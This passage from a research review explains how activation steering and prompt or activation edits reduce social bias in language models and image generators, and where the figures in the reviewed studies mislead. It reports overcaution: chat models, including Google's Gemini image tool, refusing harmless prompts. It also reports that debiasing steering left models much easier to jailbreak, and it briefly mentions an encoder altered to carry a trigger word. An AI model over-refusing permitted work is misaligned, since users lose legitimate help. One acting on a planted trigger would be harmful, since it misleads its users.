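The models got better at using information in the text, but they more often picked a person when the text didn't give enough information to choose one. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability, although it rose by 11.6 points for race. Gallegos and colleagues' prompts instead made models answer "unknown" too often.

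The study does not show whether the models became more prejudiced about appearance. Accuracy counts stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wrong answers the same, so the drop may come from the models guessing more often. Some of the gains may also come from learning the answer format, particularly for Mistral, which often gave invalid answers before training. The published statistics contain at least one error, a p-value of 1.611 (p-values cannot exceed 1). But the drops for Mistral and Llama, each roughly 90 to 110 of 788 questions, are too large to depend on such details.

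### A better score for the wrong reason

An overall bias score can improve even if the model gives more stereotyped answers. Suppose a model chooses a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated continuation for each prompt. StereoSet's formula combines two percentages into one score: L, the share of choices that are meaningful (stereotyped or anti-stereotyped), and S, the share of those meaningful choices that are stereotyped.

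| Version | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | L | S | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 48 | 32 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Steering balances the stereotypes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Steering removes unrelated answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Both kinds of steering raise the combined score from 64 to 80, so a reader can't tell them apart from that score alone. But the steering that removes unrelated answers leaves the model just as biased as before and increases the number of stereotyped answers from 48 to 60.

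Something similar seems to happen in real models. In the 2025 machine-learning workshop paper *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference. They use "intervention fidelity" for the degree to which an intervention changes a model as intended.

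They suspect that fine-tuning confines a model's activations to a narrower range of directions, so that behaviours which used to be separate start to overlap. If they are right, this matters a great deal, because nearly all chat models in use are fine-tuned. Steering can still hit its target in such models, since Karvonen and Marks nearly removed the average racial gap in four of them. But the number of applicants those models accepted also changed, which measuring only the gap would have hidden. The simplest safeguard is to report the number of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and other answers separately.

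### Behaviour close to the target

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the most careful account of how to check whether steering changed only what it should. They call this property specificity and divide it into three parts:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target.
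- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under unusual or adversarial conditions.

They reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé's own experiments aren't about social bias, but they show why the distinction matters. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to answer such requests. The related behaviour they wanted to preserve was refusing harmful requests. To test whether these refusals were robust, they put 25 jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, in front of 100 harmful requests.

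The table shows their results for a difference-of-means direction. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour used to build it, to preserve the model's tendency to refuse such requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
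| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Debiasing made all four models much less safe against jailbreaks, and nearly all the other steering methods did the same. General ability mostly held up, and an evaluation that used only ordinary harmful requests would have found little damage in three of the models.

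The activations suggest that this happens because a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to the region where harmless requests lie. Steering makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region, so it also makes the model more likely to answer the disguised request.

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt over what they had learned in training. Given the statement that Duke won a basketball championship in 1994, a steered model should answer "Duke" when asked who won that year, even if its training data said otherwise. The steering worked, and the models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no information. But they became more likely to copy irrelevant information, such as the 1996 winner when the question was about 1994.

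The same framework could apply to social bias. If an edit makes a model answer "unknown" to BBQ's ambiguous questions, the related behaviour is answering the clear questions correctly. A robust test could add a misleading sentence to the clear questions or place them inside a long document.

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with bias as one of several targets. They measured implicit bias with BBQ and explicit bias with ToxiGen, which tests whether the model agrees with toxic statements about a group. They then checked the other behaviours covered by a collection of 17 datasets, including flattery of the user, made-up facts, moral judgement and political views.

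Bias steering had fairly consistent but small benefits, possibly because the models already scored well. It also changed how often Gemma and Qwen made things up, in ways that were hard to predict. In one setting, reducing Qwen's implicit bias made its explicit bias worse, which testing on BBQ alone would have missed.

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the root mean square of the score changes on untargeted datasets. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the result is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5. This measures how much the other scores changed, but not whether they got better or worse. On all three models, removing a difference-of-means direction had a benefit five to seven times the typical side effect. Adding a direction built from multiple-choice answers slightly increased bias in Gemma and Qwen.

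### Lower strength

The easiest way to limit damage is to steer less. Siddique and colleagues tried strengths between −2 and 2 on Mistral 7B. A strength of 1.6 raised BBQ accuracy the most, by 13.6 points on the questions they used for tuning, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.8 points. Above 1.6, BBQ accuracy fell too. Steering Claude 3 Sonnet's features beyond a moderate strength also made its accuracy collapse.

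However, reducing the strength doesn't make a direction more precise. If the gender direction overlaps with the race direction, halving the strength halves both the unwanted change in race and the intended change in gender. Goyal and Daumé chose their strengths to balance answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones, but the models still became more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Rejecting steering directions that disturb ordinary behaviour may help more. Siu and colleagues compared next-word probabilities on everyday instructions with and without steering, and discarded directions that changed them too much. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled.

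### Conditional steering

Conditional steering intervenes only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to those of the prompts it was built to handle. Siu and colleagues found that, for harmfulness, it was as effective as unrestricted steering and had far fewer side effects. For made-up facts, it was generally more effective than their standard setting, and the side effects grew only slightly.

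Conditional steering performed poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues think this is because prompts that test for bias resemble the ordinary instructions they had used to set the threshold, so steering switched on too often. A question about who had trouble with a phone looks like any other reading exercise, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is easy to recognise. Conditional steering may work better where an operator already knows the task, as in hiring, and doesn't need to detect it from the model's activations.

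### Treating several biases together

If correcting one bias disturbs another, correcting them together seems the obvious answer. The best evidence for this comes from older kinds of machine learning models, which make predictions rather than write text. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study in which fairness methods aimed at one attribute made predictions less fair for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. They also cite a healthcare study in which optimising for several attributes at once gave more balanced results.

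There is less evidence about combining corrections in language models. Karvonen and Marks corrected race and gender together and left only small gaps in most cases, so two corrections can at least coexist. Chand and colleagues propose correcting biases one after another, starting with those that depend least on the rest, but they haven't tested this. Siddique and colleagues also leave combining their eight directions to future work.

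The order of corrections matters because a later one can partly undo an earlier one. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0), the race direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an activation is (2, 1). Projecting out gender gives (0, 1). Projecting out race then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a nonzero gender component again. One remedy is to first subtract the part of the race direction that overlaps with gender, which leaves (0, 1) after rescaling. Projecting out this new direction removes race without bringing gender back. Here it also reduces the activation to zero because the example has only two dimensions, whereas a real model has thousands.

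Goyal and Daumé tested a similar remedy for refusals. They took the direction for wrongly refusing harmless requests and subtracted some of its overlap with the direction for rightly refusing harmful ones. All four models then refused ordinary harmful requests about as reliably as before or slightly more so. But with jailbreaks, the share of safe responses fell by 9 to 25 percentage points.

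## Changing the prompt of an image generator

A program can change an image generator's prompt by adding a randomly chosen demographic group for each picture, or by adding a general request for diversity. It can also keep the words and change the vectors that the text encoder produces from them. With any of these methods, the denoiser can still produce a stereotyped picture from a neutral input.

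### Naming a group at random

The simplest program changes "a photo of a doctor" to "a photo of a male doctor" or "a photo of a female doctor" with equal probability. Image generators usually follow such words. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw people in 83 jobs, with prompts such as "a photo of a woman who works as a plumber". Only 0.84% of the pictures showed the wrong gender. When the prompts used "a person" instead, the more common gender in each job made up 85% of its pictures on average. Choosing "man" or "woman" by coin flip would have removed nearly all of that skew.

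Wording can matter a lot, though. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked five prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had matched poorly, including "a photo of a male dentist", and found the wrong gender in 24.6% of the pictures. Wu and colleagues found the wrong gender in 0.78% of the same model's pictures across all 83 jobs. If a model always followed "male" but followed "female" only three times in four, choosing between the two words with a fair coin would produce 62.5% men.

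Random naming also requires a list of groups and a way to recognise prompts that already imply who should appear. It can bring out other stereotypes, too. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the images of women posing for the camera came from prompts that named both a gender and a job.

### Why requests for diversity work unevenly

A phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" avoids picking a single group. The generator can follow it by putting several groups into a crowd, but for a picture of one doctor, the phrase doesn't specify which group to draw. The generator also makes each picture from one prompt and one sample of noise, with no record of earlier pictures. A service can get around this by having a language model write a different prompt for each picture.

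Some requests are also unlike anything the text encoder, CLIP, learned to represent. It was trained on captions, which mostly describe visible things. The phrase "If all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their genders" states a principle, so its effect on the image is hard to predict.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of request on historical scenes. With DALL-E 3, the number of racial groups in the picture rose in 54.7% of cases, and the number of genders in 38.6%. The paper also cites earlier work in which diversity prompts replaced a stereotype with its opposite.

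### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google added a tool to its Gemini app for generating pictures of people. Users soon complained about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the tool about three weeks after launch. By then, the tool's critics included Elon Musk (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

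Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Search, gave Google's own explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as requests for a specific kind of person ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or for scenes from a particular culture or period. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

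The diversity rule and the excessive caution were therefore separate faults, although users saw both at once. Raghavan did not describe the tuning, so it is unclear whether Google added words to users' prompts, changed the model, or both. Either way, Google applied the diversity rule to prompts that should not have produced a range of people.

### The factuality tax

Wan and colleagues measured how often this happens when the prompt includes a request for diversity. Their test set, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups took part and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

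DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 then generated images of "the faces of the representative people" in each group, with and without a request for diversity. FairFace sorted the faces into two genders and seven racial categories. A category counts as correct if the picture matches whether people in that category took part. If only white people took part and the picture also shows Black and East Asian faces, five of the seven racial categories are correct, an accuracy of 71%. The picture also shows two categories too many, an excess of 2/7, or 29 percentage points.

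The table gives the averages for DALL-E 3. The last two rows use a correction that looks up the facts first.

| Addition to the prompt | Race, accuracy | Race, excess | Gender, accuracy | Gender, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 19.0 | 78.4% | 5.2 |
| "from diverse … groups" | 56.6% | 28.4 | 71.7% | 21.3 |
| "irrespective of …" | 56.4% | 31.0 | 69.7% | 21.1 |
| "from diverse … groups", with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0 | 77.5% | 8.5 |
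| "irrespective of …", with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4 | 79.3% | 0.9 |

Both requests lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. Wan and colleagues' headline figure, a 181.66% increase in the excess, makes the effect seem much larger. That figure matches the average of the four relative increases in the table. Most of the average comes from gender, where the excess quadrupled from a low starting point. The racial excess rose by 50% to 63%.

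Changing the prompt had less effect on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose racial accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.6% with the "diverse" wording and to 60.8% with the other wording. The published gender results for the "diverse" wording are identical for the two models on all four measures, probably because of a copying error, so that comparison is unreliable.

Even without a request for diversity, both models got more than a third of the racial categories wrong. Some of these errors may come from the FairFace classifier, which has to tell East Asian from Southeast Asian faces in a generated crowd. But its weaknesses affect pictures with and without the request, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy.

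### Checking the facts before diversifying

Wan and colleagues address this problem by having a language model determine who took part and add that information to the image prompt, along with the request for diversity. The language model uses either what it learned in training or passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable, because it restored much of DALL-E 3's racial accuracy but did little for gender accuracy. In some cases the language model correctly identified that only men had taken part but still planned to include women because of the diversity request. Facts recalled from memory also gave mixed results. With the "irrespective" wording, they raised racial accuracy only to 60.9%, below the 64.9% that DALL-E 3 achieved without a diversity request. Retrieved facts raised it to 69.5%.

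However, the test favours retrieval because Wan and colleagues created the labels by searching Wikipedia in the same way. A misleading passage could therefore put the same mistake in both the label and the correction. They also tested the method only on historical scenes, so the results don't show whether it preserves diversity for an ordinary prompt such as "a doctor". The method didn't work with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which produced meaningless pictures from the longer prompts.

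Nizam and Davis's system later applied a similar idea to ordinary occupations. It looks up demographic figures for each prompt, so the default depends on the prompt, which Google's tuning had failed to achieve.

### Guiding each picture towards a random group

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the user's prompt alone and add separate instructions while the model draws. Fair Diffusion adds a term, γ, to the usual guidance at each step:

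ε = ε₀ + g(ε_p − ε₀) + γ

Here ε₀ and ε_p are the denoiser's noise estimates without and with the prompt, and g is the strength of the usual guidance. The text encoder turns descriptions such as "female person" and "male person" into vectors, and γ pushes the picture towards one description and away from the other. A coin flip decides the direction for each picture, but the user can choose other odds, such as 70 to 30. A lookup table can specify which prompts need which instructions.

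Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with portraits of people in 150 occupations. The unmodified model leaned towards women in 64 of them and towards men in 86. After the intervention, the median share of women in each group of occupations was between 46% and 54%. Some individual occupations remained skewed. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult because the model often drew the machine instead of a person.

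Because a coin flip picks the direction, Fair Diffusion only has to push hard enough in that direction and doesn't need to find a perfectly neutral "doctor". In Friedrich and colleagues' examples, changing the gender also leaves most of the original composition intact. But the method depends on the model being able to represent a concept from its description, and instructions involving non-binary people gave fragile results.

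Concept Algebra, a 2023 method by Wang, Gui and colleagues, changes the noise estimates more selectively. It finds the directions in which the estimates differ between prompts such as "a man" and "a woman". If P is the projection onto those directions, the new estimate is

ε = (I − P)ε_doctor + Pε_woman

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula takes the part that represents gender from "a woman" and everything else from "a doctor". As with Fair Diffusion, a balanced set requires choosing "man" or "woman" at random for each picture.

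### Making the encoded prompt neutral

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) edits the prompt's vector before the denoiser receives it. The method projects out the vectors for "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". Because a few phrases define gender imprecisely, it adds a calibration step that uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is removed, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor".

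If z is the original vector, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors for the two prompts in a pair, the calibrated vector is

z* = (I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ z

where n is the number of pairs and λ sets the strength. Suppose there is only one pair, the difference between its vectors has length 0.5, and λ is 12. The formula then divides the component of z along that difference by 1 + 12 × 0.5² = 4. Everything at right angles to the difference stays the same, which protects the meaning of "doctor". For image generation, Chuang and colleagues used the calibration without the projection, because they wanted to balance the gender information and not erase it.

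A single matrix, calculated from 80 jobs, was tested on 20 others with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The distance between the vectors for the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16, but the pictures changed much less. When CLIP labelled the pictures, the average fairness discrepancy for gender fell from 0.412 to 0.354, meaning the more common gender's share fell from about 79% to 75%. Human labels on a smaller sample showed a larger drop in that share, from about 83% to 76%. For race, the discrepancy fell from 0.528 to 0.455 with CLIP labels and from 0.723 to 0.589 with human labels.

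A gender-neutral prompt vector evidently doesn't guarantee a balanced mix of men and women in the images. The denoiser learned from pictures in which certain jobs appear mostly with one gender, so it may still draw a man even when the vector for "doctor" lies exactly halfway between those for "male doctor" and "female doctor".

Later tests of Chuang and colleagues' method gave conflicting results. Lian and colleagues found a similar improvement on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but on their five difficult prompts that named a gender, the share of pictures showing the wrong gender rose from 24.6% to 43.4%. Wu and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the method produced almost only men, even for 99.6% of the prompts that asked for a woman. Chuang and colleagues had used version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, so their settings may not have suited version 1.4.

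### Keeping some of the concept

Lian and colleagues point out that projecting out whole prompts can remove the job along with gender. Suppose "male doctor" is (3, 1) and "female doctor" is (3, −1), where the first number represents "doctor" and the second represents gender. Projecting out both vectors leaves nothing, because together they span the whole plane. Their difference, (0, 2), contains only gender, so projecting it out turns "male doctor" into (3, 0) and keeps the job.

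To make the difference more reliable, Lian and colleagues use GPT-5 to write several versions of each prompt, such as "a photo of a man doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor", and average their vectors. They then remove only part of the gender component. For a prompt vector of length 1, let p be the length of that component and q the length of the rest. The new length of the gender component is

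α = (E − q√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q)/p

The method then rescales the rest so that the vector still has length 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, α is about 0.24. The cosine similarity between the new vector and the original is 0.92, compared with 0.80 if the method removed the gender component completely. The formula balances the remaining gender component against the loss of similarity, each as a fraction of its maximum. It needs no tuning, but it never reduces the gender component below about 38% of its original length.

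On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average discrepancy over 34 jobs fell from 0.479 to 0.397. For the five most skewed jobs, including doctor and chief executive, it fell from 0.586 to 0.288 according to human labels. Much of the improvement therefore came from these five jobs.

The "utility guarantees" in the title limit how far the vector can move but not how much the picture can change. On prompts that named a gender, the CLIP text score fell from 32.8 to 24.2, a large drop for a method meant to preserve meaning. That was still the best score of the four debiasing methods tested, and the share of pictures with the wrong gender on the five difficult prompts rose by less than one percentage point.

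The human labels may also miss some failures. According to the supplement to *A Closed-Form Solution*, whenever the three annotators disagreed or were unsure about a person's gender, the researchers kept generating new pictures until all three agreed. Such a test would barely penalize a method that often produced ambiguous or broken figures.

### Adding a fixed correction

A program can also shift every prompt vector by a fixed amount. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, took ordinary captions containing "person" and replaced the word with "man" or "woman". Averaging the resulting vectors gave a centre for each group, m and f. They changed a prompt vector x to

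x′ = x + s₁(m − x) + s₂(f − m)

and searched for strengths s₁ and s₂ that gave an even mix for "a picture of a person" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over 20 random seeds, the model originally drew 25% men. Strengths of 0.15 and 0.10 brought this to 50%.

Chance probably explains much of this result. The chosen strengths make x′ a mixture of 85% of the original vector, 5% "man" and 10% "woman", which shifts it more towards "woman" even though the original pictures had too few men. And when Vice and colleagues used 100 seeds, the unmodified model's pictures were already evenly split by gender.

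The larger test gives better evidence on age. A shift towards "old" changed the mix from 90% young and 10% old to 53% young and 47% old. It also reduced the share of white people from 23% to 15%, and a further correction for race brought it back to 24%. The strength of every shift came from a single prompt, and a job with a different skew would need a different correction. The same vectors can also add bias. For example, an attacker could alter a text encoder so that an ordinary word such as "photo" triggers a shift.

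Wu and colleagues make the correction depend on the job. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's activations for about 257,000 short biographies from 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average feature strengths for women from those for men, giving a difference Δ. They then changed the activation z for the job's name to

z′ = z + W(γΔ)

where W converts features back into activations and γ is a small negative number. For a job outside the 28, the method combines the known differences according to their similarity to the new job.

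As published, the formula always pushes away from men, which could help with plumbers but is the wrong direction for nurses. This may partly explain the small effect. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the more common gender's average share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830, which could be chance. On the larger SDXL, the skew fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. Wu and colleagues report the lowest skew on every model, but their own figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are 82.5% for their method and 76.6% for Chuang and colleagues' calibration. However, the calibration also drew the wrong gender more often.

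The table compares the methods that edit the encoded prompt. The first two rows convert the published discrepancies into shares.

| Method | Test | More common gender, before | More common gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 20 unseen jobs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 79% | 75% |
| Partial removal | 34 jobs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 84% | 78% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 83 jobs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85% | 83% |
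| Fixed shift | "a picture of a person", 20 seeds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75% | 50% |

Because of chance, even an unbiased generator would average about 54% with 100 pictures per job, as in the first two rows, and about 62% with the ten per job that Wu and colleagues used. All three methods tested on jobs are still far above these values. For gender alone, adding "man" or "woman" to each prompt at random would probably work better than any of them.

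### When the prompt includes an object

Words for clothes, colours and objects have gender associations of their own, which tests with prompts such as "a photo of an assistant" miss. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) examined this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In CLIP's text encoder, "pink" is strongly associated with women, and "hat" is associated somewhat more with men. Together, the two words can make "an assistant wearing a pink hat" more strongly associated with women than "an assistant".

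The effect of adding an accessory to the prompt varies by job. Adding a scarf raised the bias score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while a briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries. Blue hats increased the skew for physicians, perhaps because surgeons wear blue caps. Green hats increased it for several office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. A table with one correction per occupation could not correct for all these combinations of job and accessory.

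Li, Chang and Chen tested their own method and three earlier ones on 36 occupations, with 200 pictures for each. One of the earlier methods uses the "male" and "female" vectors that Li, Shen and colleagues learned in h-space. The table shows the bias scores, where lower is better. Some scores exceed 0.71, the maximum of the usual fairness discrepancy for two groups, so they can be compared only with each other.

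| Method | Chief executive, plain | Chief executive, with object | Mechanic, plain | Mechanic, with object | Average, plain | Average, with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Learned h-space vectors | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
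| Context bias control | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Including objects in the prompt changed which jobs were skewed and by how much, and this undid some successful corrections. It didn't make the unmodified model more biased on average. Distribution guidance, which steers a batch of pictures towards a chosen mix, almost balanced pictures of chief executives, but not when the prompt included an object. FairQueue, which changes the prompt partway through generating a picture, kept the genders balanced, but its pictures often didn't show the job. On prompts with objects, it scored 0.45 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.63 for the unmodified model and 0.62 for context bias control, the new method.

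Context bias control projects a gender direction out of the vectors for selected words in the prompt, but saves the part it removes. At each drawing step, it estimates whether the unfinished picture leans towards one gender and, if so, adds back some of the component for the other gender. The generator doesn't need retraining, but the estimate requires a small network trained on 1,000 pictures of each gender.

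The result depends on which words are edited. In "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", removing the "woman" component from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone barely changed the gender of the person shown. Editing either whole phrase, "an assistant" or "a pink hat", produced an image of a man. Neighbouring words share information inside the model, so the association can remain in a word that the method doesn't edit.

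Editing both phrases at once produced a hat with nobody wearing it. The vector for "woman" also represents "human", and removing too much of it removed the person. Li, Chang and Chen therefore suggest leaving the main subject alone and editing only the words for clothes and objects. But their pictures still contained other associations. Assistants in pink hats often stood in green fields, and people carrying briefcases wore suits.

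## Changing an image generator's activations while it draws

The denoiser can draw a stereotyped picture even from a neutral prompt vector, so several methods change its activations at each drawing step. Most of them work in h-space, the narrowest layer of the U-Net in older Stable Diffusion models. They differ in how they find a concept there and how they decide which group each picture should show.

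### Learning what a missing word contributed

Li and colleagues find a concept vector without labelled photographs. They first generate pictures from a prompt such as "a female face". They then add noise to each picture and have the generator estimate that noise, as it learned to do in training. This time the prompt is just "a face", so the estimates are slightly worse than with the full prompt. The program adds a vector c to the h-space activations and adjusts it until the estimates are as accurate as possible. The generator's weights stay fixed, so c can only improve the estimates by supplying what the prompt leaves out.

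The vector it looks for is

c* = argmin Σ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y⁻, c)‖²

where x_t is a picture of a woman with noise ε added, t is the drawing step, y⁻ is the encoded prompt without "female", and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The sum runs over many pictures and steps.

The bias experiments used the prompts "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a person", and similar prompts for men and for Black, white and Asian people. Training a vector for each concept took 1,000 generated pictures and 10,000 steps. Each vector has 81,920 numbers, one for each dimension of h-space, and the program uses the same vector at every drawing step.

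This procedure can't separate gender from anything else the pictures have in common. If most of the generated women smile and have long hair, c may come to represent those traits too, because the prompt "a photo of a person" also omits them.

Subtracting a concept's vector also works less well than adding a vector learned for the opposite concept. Li and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to produce sexual images, where unmodified Stable Diffusion gave an inappropriate picture 37% of the time. Subtracting a "sexual" vector lowered this to 30%, while adding a vector learned from pictures without sexual content lowered it to 22%. This is a good reason to learn separate "male" and "female" vectors instead of adding or subtracting a single one.

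To draw a doctor, the program picks one of the K group vectors with probability 1/K and adds it at every step:

h ← h + c_k

Li and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 36 occupations, generating 150 pictures of each and using CLIP to label them. They repeated the test with the word "successful" in every prompt, which often makes the model draw more men.

| Average deviation ratio | Unmodified model | With learned vectors |
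|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Race (Black, white, Asian) | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" | 0.48 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the more common gender's average share fell from 84% to about 58%. The vectors came from prompts about a "person" and still worked for most jobs, so a user doesn't have to learn new ones for each occupation. When Li and colleagues added other vectors, such as age, to the gender vectors, the average gender ratio fell further, to 0.12.

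### Why some jobs stay skewed

The ratio fell much more for some jobs than for others. It fell from 0.92 to 0.00 for doctors and from 1.00 to 0.14 for mechanics, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers, from 0.92 to 0.72 for hairdressers, and from 1.00 to 0.62 for nurses.

For the jobs that stayed skewed, the deviation ratio gives a rough estimate of how often a vector failed. Suppose half the pictures of nurses get the "female" vector and all show women, while the other half get the "male" vector but a fraction f still show women. The overall share of women is then 0.5 + 0.5f, so the deviation ratio is f. By this estimate, the "male" vector failed in about 62% of the nurse pictures that got it, and the "female" vector failed in about 80% of the construction worker pictures that got it.

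Nine of the 36 occupations had a ratio of exactly 0.00. Choosing a vector at random for each picture would rarely give so many perfect splits, so the researchers probably drew equal numbers of pictures with each vector. Random choice would produce slightly larger imbalances.

Li and colleagues added every vector at the same strength, which was evidently too weak for some jobs. A fixed strength may be too small to overcome the existing bias or large enough to do damage, so *EquiSteer* tries to adapt the strength to each picture. It adds a randomly chosen group's vector to the outputs of the cross-attention layers instead of h-space, with a separate vector for each layer and step. The method first decides whether a picture needs correcting. If it does, the method removes the group directions already present in the activations and then sets the new vector's strength to suit them.

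Later tests of the learned h-space vectors seem to disagree with the original results, partly because they used different jobs. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the vectors on doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The more common gender's average share fell only from 90% to 72%, a deviation ratio of about 0.43. This is close to the average of 0.42 in Li and colleagues' original results for doctors, nurses and receptionists.

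Li, Chang and Chen's result is harder to reconcile with the original, because the vectors barely changed the average across 36 occupations. The vectors must have had little effect on most occupations, or made the results worse for some.

### Guiding a batch towards a chosen mix

Choosing a gender for each picture in advance can force the generator to turn one that already looks strongly female into a picture of a man. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by setting a target gender balance for the whole batch, so the generator mostly alters the pictures that are easiest to change.

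Their method needs a small classifier that reads the h-space activations at each drawing step and estimates each person's group. Averaging its estimates over the batch gives a predicted mix, p̂. The program measures how far p̂ is from the target mix, p_ref, and changes the activations h in the direction that reduces this distance L fastest:

h ← h − γ ∇L(p̂, p_ref)

The constant γ sets the strength. At each step, the program repeats the estimate and the correction.

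Borderline pictures change first because of how the classifier calculates probabilities. If it assigns a probability p that a picture shows a woman, a small change in the activations alters that probability in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.24 when p is 0.60 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so the correction pushes the ambiguous face about 12 times as hard as the clearly female one. Parihar and colleagues confirmed that faces near the boundary were easy to convert, while forcing other faces to change often distorted them.

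On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the more common gender's share fell from 72% to 52% for people in general, from 75% to 51% for doctors, and from 67% to 57% for firefighters. Results for race and age were weaker. The fairness discrepancy for race fell from 0.356 to 0.191 for doctors and from 0.423 to 0.186 for firefighters. The discrepancy for age fell from 0.488 to 0.194.

Assigning a gender to each picture in advance, with the same classifier, balanced Stable Diffusion almost as well as using a batch target. For doctors, the discrepancy was 0.021 with assigned genders and 0.015 with a batch target, and for firefighters it was 0.097 and 0.093. The main argument for a batch target on this model is therefore that it damages individual pictures less.

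The target can also be uneven. Parihar and colleagues set a target of 80% men and 20% women for a generator of celebrity-style faces. The result missed the target by about 12 percentage points, compared with 34 for the unmodified generator. Targets that combined attributes were even harder to match. When the target was equal shares of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the discrepancy fell from 0.684 to 0.224. When eyeglasses were added as a third attribute, making eight groups, it fell only from 0.768 to 0.408.

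A batch target suits someone who needs many pictures at once. On the same face generator, the gender discrepancy was 0.046 with batches of 100 and 0.108 with batches of two, compared with 0.178 without correction. With a single picture, the generator could reach an even predicted gender mix only by drawing a face whose gender the classifier can't determine.

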